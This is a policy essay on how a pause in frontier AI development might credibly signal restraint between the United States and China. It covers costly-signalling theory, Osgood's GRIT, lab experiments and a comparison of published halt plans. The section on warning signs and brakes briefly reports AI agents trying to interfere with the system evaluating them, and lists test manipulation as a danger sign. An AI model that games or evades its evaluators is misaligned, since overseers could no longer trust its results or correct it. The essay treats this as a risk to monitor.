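The most detailed application of this theory to AI is Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if it could easily do so. The aim is to make a frightened adversary less likely to attack before the United States gains that ability. The paper expressly excludes the option of not developing superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States keeps building AI and promises not to threaten its adversaries afterwards, so the results apply to a halt only where they don't depend on the United States acquiring the technology.

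They take their list of signals from the political scientist Kai Quek, who added two mechanisms to Fearon's two. A country incurs instalment costs later, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them by behaving as promised. The examples in the table adapt all four mechanisms to a halt.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does keeping the promise save money or reputation? | Example in a halt |
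|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A president's public vow |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Revenue lost in the first months |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | No | Upkeep of idle data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a possible refund | Yes | A deposit held by another country |

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found through experiments that each of the four mechanisms can improve credibility when costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when low.

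Patell and Guest reject sunk and instalment costs as proof of restraint, for much the same reason that sunk costs failed above. An aggressive country gains more from calming its rivals, so it will accept any loss that a restrained one would. Suppose the leader would lose 5 in a war and gain 20 from trampling. A restrained leader would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 25. Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but in the paper's basic model they do so without revealing who is trustworthy. If the penalty for trampling is larger than the gain, even an aggressive country will hold back, so its rivals no longer need to know its intentions.

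A large enough penalty is hard to find, because a country with a decisive lead in AI might ignore any fine, boycott or loss of reputation that would hurt it today. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and other governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

While a halt lasts, the leader does not gain the overwhelming power that would make penalties trivial. But the problem returns if the leader could resume and win quickly. In the two-meeting model, suppose that winning alone is worth 5 at the first meeting and 20 at the second, because superintelligence is close by then. A first move can then separate trustworthy countries from untrustworthy ones only if each starts out at least 62% confident in the other. At 67% they would cooperate without any signal, so a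 signal can make a difference only in the narrow range between the two. A halt is therefore better evidence of good intentions if the leader stops well short of superintelligence than if it stops just before reaching it.

The second difficulty that Patell and Guest describe, the type-shift problem, affects a halt just as badly. A country's intentions can change when its leaders do, or when the same leaders begin to think they can win. In the worked example, a halt raised the follower's estimate to exactly two thirds. If there is a 10% chance that a trustworthy government will later be replaced by an untrustworthy one, the estimate falls to 60% and the follower races. To offset this, the halt would have to raise the estimate to 74%, so only about 35% of untrustworthy leaders could be willing to fake a halt, instead of half.

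Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for it, or that refuse to help with it, whoever gives the orders. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably. A system that is good at research could also help to invent weapons, and one that helps to build its successor would have to pass the restriction on. A halt avoids much of this because the more capable system isn't built. The United States would still have to show that it has no secret project, which Patell and Guest think might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country.

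Their conclusion is more hopeful than these obstacles suggest, because a rival may not need complete reassurance. A modest signal might be enough to stop it from attacking if it already doubts that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would abuse it. Such a signal might also be enough for a follower that needs to be two-thirds sure, if it starts out close to that.

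### Whether a reversible halt signals anything

A government can repeal any law it passes, so every halt is reversible to some degree. If the leading country could resume without further loss and without anyone noticing, it would have sacrificed only what it gave up during the halt, and an untrustworthy country would gladly accept that loss for a chance to win alone. Schelling observed that visible loopholes make a threat less credible, and the same is true of a promise.

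Most halts would set the leader back even if it later resumed, though, because researchers leave, chips go out of date and the follower has time to narrow the gap. A one-week halt is almost no evidence of trustworthiness, since an untrustworthy leader could wait a week and keep its lead. A year-long halt is better evidence, but only if the lead shrinks in the meantime.

The reactions of companies and investors can also make a halt harder to reverse. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, models two leaders who need to trust each other before they cooperate. If competing companies make expensive changes because they expect cooperation, a well-meaning leader can reveal their intentions just by announcing them. On that reasoning, Beijing should watch the AI industry as well as the White House. If investors cancelled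 data centres after an American halt, resuming would mean paying to start them again. If construction continued as before, the industry would probably be expecting a short halt, and China would have reason to expect the same.

A halt of this kind would both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that military mobilisation also does both, since a government pays for its troops whatever happens and becomes more likely to win if war comes. Leaders did not bluff in earlier models, which allowed for only one effect at a time, but bluffing became possible once Slantchev combined the two. Mobilising is the opposite of disarming, so the result may not apply exactly to a halt, but it is a reason not to assume that an expensive halt is sincere.

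The leader could go further and give up its ability to resume. Schelling noted that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. For AI, that might mean dismantling the largest computing clusters. This would be much more convincing than switching them off, but it would leave the leader unable to respond if the follower cheated.

Patell and Guest suggest something less drastic, a form of escrow in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They see three main difficulties with escrow. If the assets had a fixed return date, an aggressive country could wait until then to act. A deposit large enough to deter it might be politically impossible, and a country with powerful AI might take the assets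 back by force. Force is less of a worry if the leading country has stopped before developing AI that powerful. They concede that such arrangements are far outside current policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept one today.

Ideally, the halt would be hard for the leader to reverse while the follower held back and easy to reverse if the follower raced. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an untrustworthy leader gains only 1 by resuming against a follower that has stopped, so any penalty above 1 would deter it, and the follower would not have to trust it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar view without game theory. It argues that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained, and that a pact could provide this without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But if winning alone is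 worth 20, the penalty has to exceed 16, and it is hard to see how a leader could impose one that large on itself without the follower's help.

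## The case for small first steps that depend on a reply

A leader can avoid some of these difficulties by risking less at the start. It announces a limited concession, lets the other side check it, and then extends or withdraws it depending on the response. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea during the Cold War. He reasoned that each superpower armed because the other did, and hoped that each could also disarm in response to the other, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

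A leader that starts with a small step can be less confident that its rival will match it. In the assurance game, a leader that halts fully gains 2 if the rival matches it and loses 2 if the rival exploits it, so it needs at least an even chance of a match. If it instead takes a step a tenth as large, it risks only 0.2 but still stands to gain 2 if a matched step leads to full mutual restraint. The step is then worth taking once the chance of a match exceeds 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. But if both sides stop after one small step, the gain is also only 0.2, and the leader again needs an even chance.

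### Osgood's rules

Osgood called his scheme "an arms race in reverse" and named it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the six rules from his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In short, they tell the country that moves first to do the following:

1. Start with low-risk steps, and take bigger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
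2. Vary the steps across places and fields, including science, trade and culture as well as weapons.
3. Keep the opponent from predicting the field, place or time of a step before the announcement.
4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if the policy is a trick.
5. Announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite some kind of response.
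6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent doesn't respond or tensions rise elsewhere.

The first rule ties the risk to the opponent's response, and under the last rule the initiator continues even without one. The initiator can follow both by taking steps of about the same size until the opponent responds, and only then taking larger ones. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that each step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the initiator, yet large enough to convince the opponent that something has changed. There may be no step that meets both conditions.

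The usual historical examples are Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and the American and Soviet withdrawals of non-strategic nuclear weapons in 1991. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compared GRIT with two other strategies, using the removal of warheads from missiles as an example. Under GRIT, a country announces that it has removed 50 warheads, plans to remove more and will not hide the work from satellites, and it invites its rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50 warheads, makes that known and waits. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival does the same or something equivalent.

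Unilateral disarmament is much more drastic than a small first step. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, defined it as one side totally and rapidly dismantling its military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, regardless of what the opponent does. Its advocates still expect the opponent to follow.

| Strategy | Acts before the rival commits itself? | Continues if the first step gets no response? | Specifies the response it wants? |
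|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Yes | Yes, for a time | Not necessarily |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional reciprocity | No | No | Yes |
| Unilateral disarmament | Yes | Yes | No |

Tit-for-tat is the best known of these because it won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. A player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. GRIT is more patient, which matters against a cautious opponent. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* models a state that responds to a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose that two countries each add 6 missiles a year, until one of them adds only 2. Under the model's rule, the other adds 4 the next year, the average of 2 and its own previous 6. If the initiator stays at 2, its rival adds 3 the year after and then 2.5. If the initiator returns to strict tit-for-tat after its gesture,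 each country ends up alternating between 4 and 6.

But by the time the two countries are adding nearly equal numbers, the patient one is about 8 missiles behind. If its rival keeps adding 6 a year whatever happens, the patient country falls behind by another 4 every year until it gives up.

### Tests in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested these ideas mainly with versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Players in the standard game must cooperate fully or not at all, so they can't make a partial gesture. *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues) therefore used a game that allowed degrees of cooperation. Marc Pilisuk and Jerome Skolnick then tested Osgood's proposal directly in 1968. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) used an arms-race game that let some players request an inspection of the other side's weapons or launch a "sudden death" surprise attack.

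Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University and several colleagues tested the parts of GRIT separately. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its moves, kept its word and retaliated somewhat when players exploited it. The second opponent made deceptive announcements, the third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. The gap disappeared near the end, after all four opponents had switched to constant, unannounced cooperation.

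Because the tit-for-tat opponent never communicated, GRIT may have done better because of its announcements more than its pattern of moves. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) tested the effect of wording by giving some of their 48 players a note after the tenth round. One version said, "If you cooperate, I will." Another promised to cooperate unconditionally, because that was how both players would earn the most. Both notes led to more cooperation than no note, but the unconditional promise worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

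A leader that restrains its AI industry first is exposed in the same way, because its rival can see the move before choosing its own. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied who moved first in games with 96 players. GRIT brought more cooperation than a control strategy even when the opponent moved first, and still did after the opponent had stopped retaliating.

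Proportionate retaliation may also help. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women played against an opponent they could penalise by 10 points. When the opponent later promised to cooperate, players it had penalised by 10 points in return were at first more cooperative than those it had penalised by 5 or 20. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed experiments, simulations and studies of relations between states. The experiments and the studies of states both supported general reciprocity, combined with unilateral first steps when two rivals are stuck in mutual competition.

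The results are encouraging about how people respond to clear, friendly announcements, but less informative about superintelligence. Lindskold's players faced programmed opponents for low stakes. Exploiting an opponent earned extra points for one round, but nobody could win permanently. If a player could have ended the game by exploiting a friendly opponent once, GRIT might have done much worse.

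### Reciprocity among three great powers

In *Three Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocity in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. To test for reciprocity, researchers score events by how friendly or hostile they are, then check whether one country's past behaviour helps predict another's, after allowing for the second country's own habits. Goldstein and Freeman found that the three countries did reciprocate, and that their relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

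Goldstein and Freeman (1991) found in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* that all three governments partly responded to each other and partly kept doing what they had done before. This mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine was fairly stable.

A rival that acts partly out of routine will respond slowly, which is a good reason to keep a gesture going. Suppose 70% of the rival's behaviour each month repeats what it did the month before and 30% copies the other country's behaviour. If the other country becomes friendlier by 10 points and stays that way, the rival becomes friendlier by 3 points after one month, 5.1 after two and 8.8 after six. If the gesture ended after two months, the rival would be only about halfway to the full 10-point response.

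Countries can reciprocate hostility as well as cooperation, so reciprocity doesn't guarantee that relations improve. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, studied 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether a pair would become more cooperative in the long run. States that did become more cooperative responded either to each other or to American actions, but such responses were not enough on their own.

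### A 60-day delay to a training run

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* quotes a nuclear version of the temporary first step, which the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1985. The United States would put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and would make the cut permanent if the Soviets did.

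Suppose an American company plans to start its largest training run yet on March 1. The U.S. government announces a 60-day delay and invites China to take a comparable step. If China does so by day 45, the delay will last another 60 days. Otherwise, the run will start on April 30.

The announcement follows most of Osgood's rules, but the condition for an extension makes the second stage closer to conditional reciprocity. Lindskold and Finch's results suggest that the government should present the first 60 days as a promise it will keep whatever China does, and attach the condition only to the extension. If China doesn't respond, under Osgood's sixth rule the government would try something else, such as sharing the results of safety tests, instead of abandoning the whole policy.

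A matching delay is hard to define. China may have no run of that size planned, in which case it would give up nothing by waiting. Or its next run might only match what the American company has already built, so waiting would hold China back without making the most advanced systems any safer. Washington could accept a different response, such as a visit to confirm the size of China's largest run or a delay in releasing a powerful open-weight model. GRIT allows this, but accepting substitutes gives both governments more room to argue about whether a response is good enough. They could discuss that beforehand, though doing so would reduce the surprise that Osgood wanted. Bunn and Holloway found that in most cases where unilateral steps led to cooperation, the two sides had talked before either acted.

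The delay is also hard to see. The Soviet Union could have checked much of what Garwin proposed by satellite, but a data centre may look just as busy when a training run is late, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments. Switching off an entire computing cluster would help, though it would cost much more. China might also suspect that the run was behind schedule anyway. Publishing the start date months in advance would help with that.

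The leader could easily resume, since it would still have the chips and staff, but it would lose time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a 60-day delay would use up at most 29% of it. The loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited. Finke also reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a rival could not build one from scratch during the delay. But if the leader repeated the delay twice without a response, it could lose six of its seven months, which limits how long it can wait for a reply.

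Finke notes that a fixed time limit in a treaty is easy to verify and has good precedents. But developers who expect it to expire can spend the time preparing a larger effort, and anyone who wants the limit lifted knows when to lobby. A 60-day delay would have the same weaknesses. If the company used the delay to assemble more chips for the same run, China could reasonably conclude that it had given up nothing.

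### Warning signs and brakes

Osgood wanted each step to reduce distrust, but Wagman's proposed pact does not depend on trust. The two governments would agree beforehand on signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability too fast for safeguards to keep up, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. When those signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

The suggested signs include rapid growth in how much AI research the systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing. The company building the system would see most of these first, and perhaps be the only one to see them. A rival could more easily observe a large increase in computing power, but that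 is weaker evidence of danger.

Setting the thresholds would be difficult too. Wagman cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If any such attempt triggered the brakes, the pact would begin with a pause. If the threshold were higher, the governments would have to agree on how much worse the behaviour must become to trigger them.

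Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty large enough, that complying is rational. With certain detection, as assumed earlier, the penalty must exceed 1 when winning alone is worth 5 and 16 when it is worth 20. These thresholds double to 2 and 32 if the chance of detection is 50%, and rise to 10 and 160 if it is 10%. Early brakes reduce the penalty needed because they apply before cheating can bring such a large prize.

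A leading country could begin this kind of pact alone by publishing its warning signs and applying them to its own companies. If one of the signs led to a 60-day delay, China would learn more than from a delay on an arbitrary date, because it could check whether the United States delayed again the next time the same sign appeared.

### Too cheap to convince, too dangerous to resume

Supporters of a full halt can object that a government set on winning would wait 60 days if that persuaded its rival to wait too. The follower could fake its response for the same reason, matching a series of small steps and then cheating when the stakes were high enough. Low-stakes first rounds had the same weakness in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. GRIT addresses this by making the steps larger over time, but with AI this eventually leads to a step that neither side can safely get wrong.

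Critics of halting first can object that even small steps give away leverage, and that a patient initiator teaches its rival to wait for more. The first objection is weaker against a small step than against a full halt. In the Nash example where the follower gains by racing alone, a full halt reduced the leader's treaty share by 2.5 points. A step that changed both no-deal payoffs by a tenth as much would reduce it by 0.25 points. The second objection is harder to answer if the two countries are competing over real interests. Horowitz, who had some sympathy for unilateral initiatives, thought their advocates gave too little weight to national interests and irrational behaviour by officials under stress.

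Threatening to resume can also damage a government's credibility. Suppose a government delays a training run because it says the technology could kill everyone, then threatens to start the run unless China responds. China may believe the warning about the technology and doubt that the government would really go ahead, or it may believe the threat and conclude that the talk of extinction was a bargaining tactic.

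A leader with the assurance payoffs can honestly call the race dangerous and still threaten to resume it if others don't reciprocate, because it prefers racing to being the only one that stops. But if a government expects a race to end in disaster and would therefore rather stop alone than race, its threat to resume isn't credible.

A government can avoid some of the conflict by being more specific. It might say that the delayed run is probably safe but that one or two more like it might not be, so resuming would be a calculated risk. It could also let the delay expire on a date set in advance, without presenting the expiry as a punishment. This would be closer to the spirit of Horowitz's rule that an initiative is made in good faith only if it comes with no demand for reciprocal action.

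If the government thinks even the next training run is too dangerous, it needs some other way to respond to a rival that keeps going, such as tighter limits on chips. Its delay is then a commitment to halt rather than a small step it can take back, and it carries all the risk that starting small was supposed to avoid.

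## How published halt plans expect other countries to join

Anyone who publishes a plan to stop or slow AI development has to decide who should move first and why other countries would follow. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, calls on countries to legislate against superintelligence immediately and build lasting international institutions afterwards. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, want the United States and China to stop together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper mentions another route, in which the United States pauses alone and uses the pause as leverage.

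In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*. In its scenario, Plan A, the two governments agree on joint controls years before the main pause. By December the group wanted the United States to pause first, as Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which began this exchange, proposes a three-step slowdown, and Anthropic took one of the steps on its own.

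| Plan | Who moves first | When restraint begins | What draws others in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Any country, at once | Before lasting international institutions exist | Persuasion and example |
| Domestic pause (MIRI) | United States | Before a deal | Unspecified leverage |
| Pause, then talks (Lifland) | United States | Before a deal | A signal of seriousness |
| Three steps (Amodei) | One company, then democracies | Before a deal with China | Competition and law; export controls protect the lead |
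| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China together | With the deal | Persuasion for the two leaders; benefits, chip controls, sanctions and force for the rest |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | United States proposes a deal | Main pause comes years after the deal | Shared fear and an enforced tie |

### Plans in which one country stops first

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0 sets up laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international bodies to keep rivalry between states or a rogue project from undoing those controls. Phase 2 is for developing AI that people can control. ControlAI wants countries to coordinate and warns against a solution that one power imposes on the others.

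The order of the phases creates a problem for the first country to act, because it gives up its most advanced AI development in Phase 0 but gets the main protection against governments that defect only in Phase 1. This delay does little harm if the big powers all legislate at about the same time. If only one does, its example is the only new reason for the others to follow, since they had already heard the warning about extinction. The plan assumes that this will be enough. Any pressure on China would also weaken over time, because China would have less reason to comply as it made more of its own chips.

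In MIRI's summary, the United States would pause after an AI disaster serious enough to create broad support for stopping. It could pause alone if it was confident that other countries' technology was not yet dangerous, and could use the pause as "leverage to later enact a global pause". MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and politically easier.

It does not explain where the leverage would come from. In the Nash example, a halt usually reduced what the leader could get from a treaty. A halt might help if China feared that the United States would restart, because Washington could then offer to make the pause permanent in exchange for a Chinese one. But a threat to resume the kind of work that had just caused a disaster would be hard to believe.

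Lifland describes more clearly what a first move would do. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too. Lifland thinks China must take part because getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

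This plan limits what the United States loses if it has misjudged China, but it gives China a reason to stall, because the pause lasts as long as the talks look serious. Even with a fixed date for resuming, Washington would have to decide whether promising talks justified an extension.

Companies face a similar problem. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single developer that ends if others do not follow, with staff moving to safety and product work during the pause. Irving concedes that such a pause is not necessarily easier to get than an unconditional one. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, and companies don't usually do that. Governments do act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, but they often interpret it in the most threatening way.

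### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The three steps are therefore a plan to slow down, and they don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
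3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with close attention to verification.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies. He also thinks competitors might follow voluntarily. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

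This argument is based on experience and is more specific than anything in *A Narrow Path*. But it is about how companies influence one another when they compete for the same staff and customers, and it gives the Chinese government no obvious reason to slow its own developers.

Amodei says much less about why China would agree to coordinate. The November essay combines talks on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls". The September one asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing rejected the plan within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If Washington intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they protect the American lead but give China no incentive to join.

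Amodei's plan depends on protecting the lead because the lead determines how far democracies can slow down by themselves. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, Chinese projects could pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead. Suppose that the lead is seven months, as Finke estimated, and that both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the United States drops to half speed and China doesn't, China catches up after 14 months. In that time the United States makes seven months' worth of progress, so it gains seven extra months for safety work.

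If chip controls hold China to three quarters of its normal speed, China takes 28 months to catch up and the United States gains 14 months. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers use it to make models safer. On these assumptions, the United States can gain the extra year without Chinese cooperation if the controls are in place, but not from the seven-month lead alone.

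Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a larger lead is safe. Faced with an overwhelming American advantage, Beijing could think it was running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If that is right, the measures that allow Amodei's slowdown also make China less willing to join it.

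### Why two rivals would stop together

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, developers in the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually covers the whole world. Under their plan, neither country has to stop before the other.

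They sketch one possible path towards this. The two governments begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs. After that they negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance. The halt takes effect with the formal agreement.

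Trump and Xi have already taken one of these early steps by agreeing to open an incident channel. But a government that hopes to win could accept every step that comes before negotiating limits. These steps make a halt easier to arrange once both sides want one, but they don't give either side a reason to want it.

Scher and colleagues rely on persuasion for that. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to halt in mid-2025, but believe leaders would find the political will if they understood the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. That may be true, but governments can accept the danger and still disagree about how to reduce it. Amodei takes the risks seriously and concludes that democracies must stay ahead.

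Plan A offers China a more concrete reason to agree. In the scenario, an American president who sees that the race is out of control proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, argues that Chinese leaders share many American worries about the speed of change and that, because China is losing the race, "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Goldstein and Salib also think that China wants to avoid permanent second place, though they would add the threat of throttling.

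In Plan A, the tie between the two countries depends on chips. They jointly control the supply of new chips and track down about 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit, so neither has to trust the other. Development then continues under a shared limit on capabilities, which the countries raise together. They pause only in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as able as the best human minds, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to work on safety.

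A tie gives China more than it gives the United States. In the earlier Nash example, the leader could expect 3 if talks failed and the follower 2. If a treaty worth 10 gives each of them 5, the follower gains 3 and the leader gains 2. The leader still does better than by racing, but only if its government believes it would get as little as 3 without a treaty, and Trump has shown no sign of believing that. The forecasters tried to make China's response realistic, but they simply assumed that the American government would have unusual foresight and determination. The scenario therefore assumes the cooperation of the country with more to give up.

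Friedman's main objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. Friedman reports that individual forecasters put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48%. If the 48% figure assumes that the agreement exists, the chance that it comes about and stays intact for ten years is about 2% to 8%.

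The forecasters recommend Plan A but don't predict that it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to publish the plan, but it doesn't give other governments another reason to join.

Lifland's order of events also weakens the plan's own argument that China would value an enforced tie because it is behind. If the United States pauses first and China keeps going, the gap shrinks, and China can catch up without signing anything. A pause long enough to prove that the United States is serious might remove much of the tie's value to China.

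### How two leaders could bring in everyone else

The plans differ on how much the remaining countries matter. In Plan A, they eventually follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. MIRI takes these countries more seriously because it believes a single reckless project anywhere could kill everyone.

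In a post defending the draft treaty, MIRI lists several ways in which countries outside it could cause trouble:

- Members have to watch them, which is expensive, especially while the coalition is small.
- Companies and governments inside the treaty could move forbidden research to their territory.
- A few skilled researchers who emigrate could speed up their programmes considerably.
- Their companies could undercut competitors that pay the costs of compliance, which would then lobby against joining.

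MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join and penalising those that don't. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines for making them, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring, so that smaller countries could join later at lower cost.

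A simple example shows why MIRI wants both the United States and China at the start. Suppose a government values the benefits of membership at 3 and the AI ambitions it would give up at 6, and staying out would lose it trade worth 10 times the coalition's share of the world economy. It should join once that share exceeds 30%. The United States and China together produce around two fifths of world output, which is above the threshold, but the United States alone produces only about a quarter.

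Control of chips is the best-supported part of MIRI's case. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate production of the special memory the chips need. Existing chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind.

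The controls would work much better with China inside the coalition. China is trying to reproduce every part of this supply chain, though its progress has been slow so far, and if excluded, it would have the motive and the means to supply other outsiders. The argument therefore supports the claim that the United States and China could restrain everyone else, but it offers little help in getting China to sign. MIRI also warns that better algorithms could eventually let outsiders do more with fewer chips, although it expects this to take many years for a country with little computing power.

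If rewards, chip controls and sanctions all failed, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit force. Its "Protective Actions" include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and air strikes on AI hardware. Members could take these actions only as a last resort, and would have to explain them publicly and stop once the danger had passed. They could act against countries outside the treaty as well as fellow members, and they promise not to retaliate against one another for doing so.

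That promise would not bind a country that never signed. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and a government could reasonably deny that training a model is one. Force is also much more dangerous against countries with nuclear weapons, such as India and Russia, than it was against Iran, which had none when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A treaty might still limit the spread of nuclear weapons after one such failure, but by MIRI's account one failure with superintelligence could cause human extinction.

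The terms for leaving could also discourage countries from joining. A member that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. These terms reassure the other members, but a cautious government might hesitate to give up its ability to rebuild. The draft makes staying out less attractive by threatening non-members with the same force.

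### What a country without a frontier developer could do

In proposals for middle powers, countries that can't build superintelligence would first agree among themselves and then use their trade, supplies and diplomacy to press the countries that can. The middle powers have good reason to try, since they would share the consequences of an accident and would have little say over whoever built it first.

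A middle power that only bans superintelligence at home gives up very little, so the ban is a weak signal. It also doesn't slow the leaders. The ban could still give others a model law to copy, or stop companies from moving there to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

A few countries have something more valuable to withhold. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary members because of TSMC and ASML, and South Korea is in a similar position because of its memory companies. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's most advanced machines, nobody could replace them soon. But factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, so the effect on the AI race would take years to build up. The Netherlands already keeps those machines out of China, so a ban on exports to everyone would hurt the American supply chain first and could help China relative to the United States.

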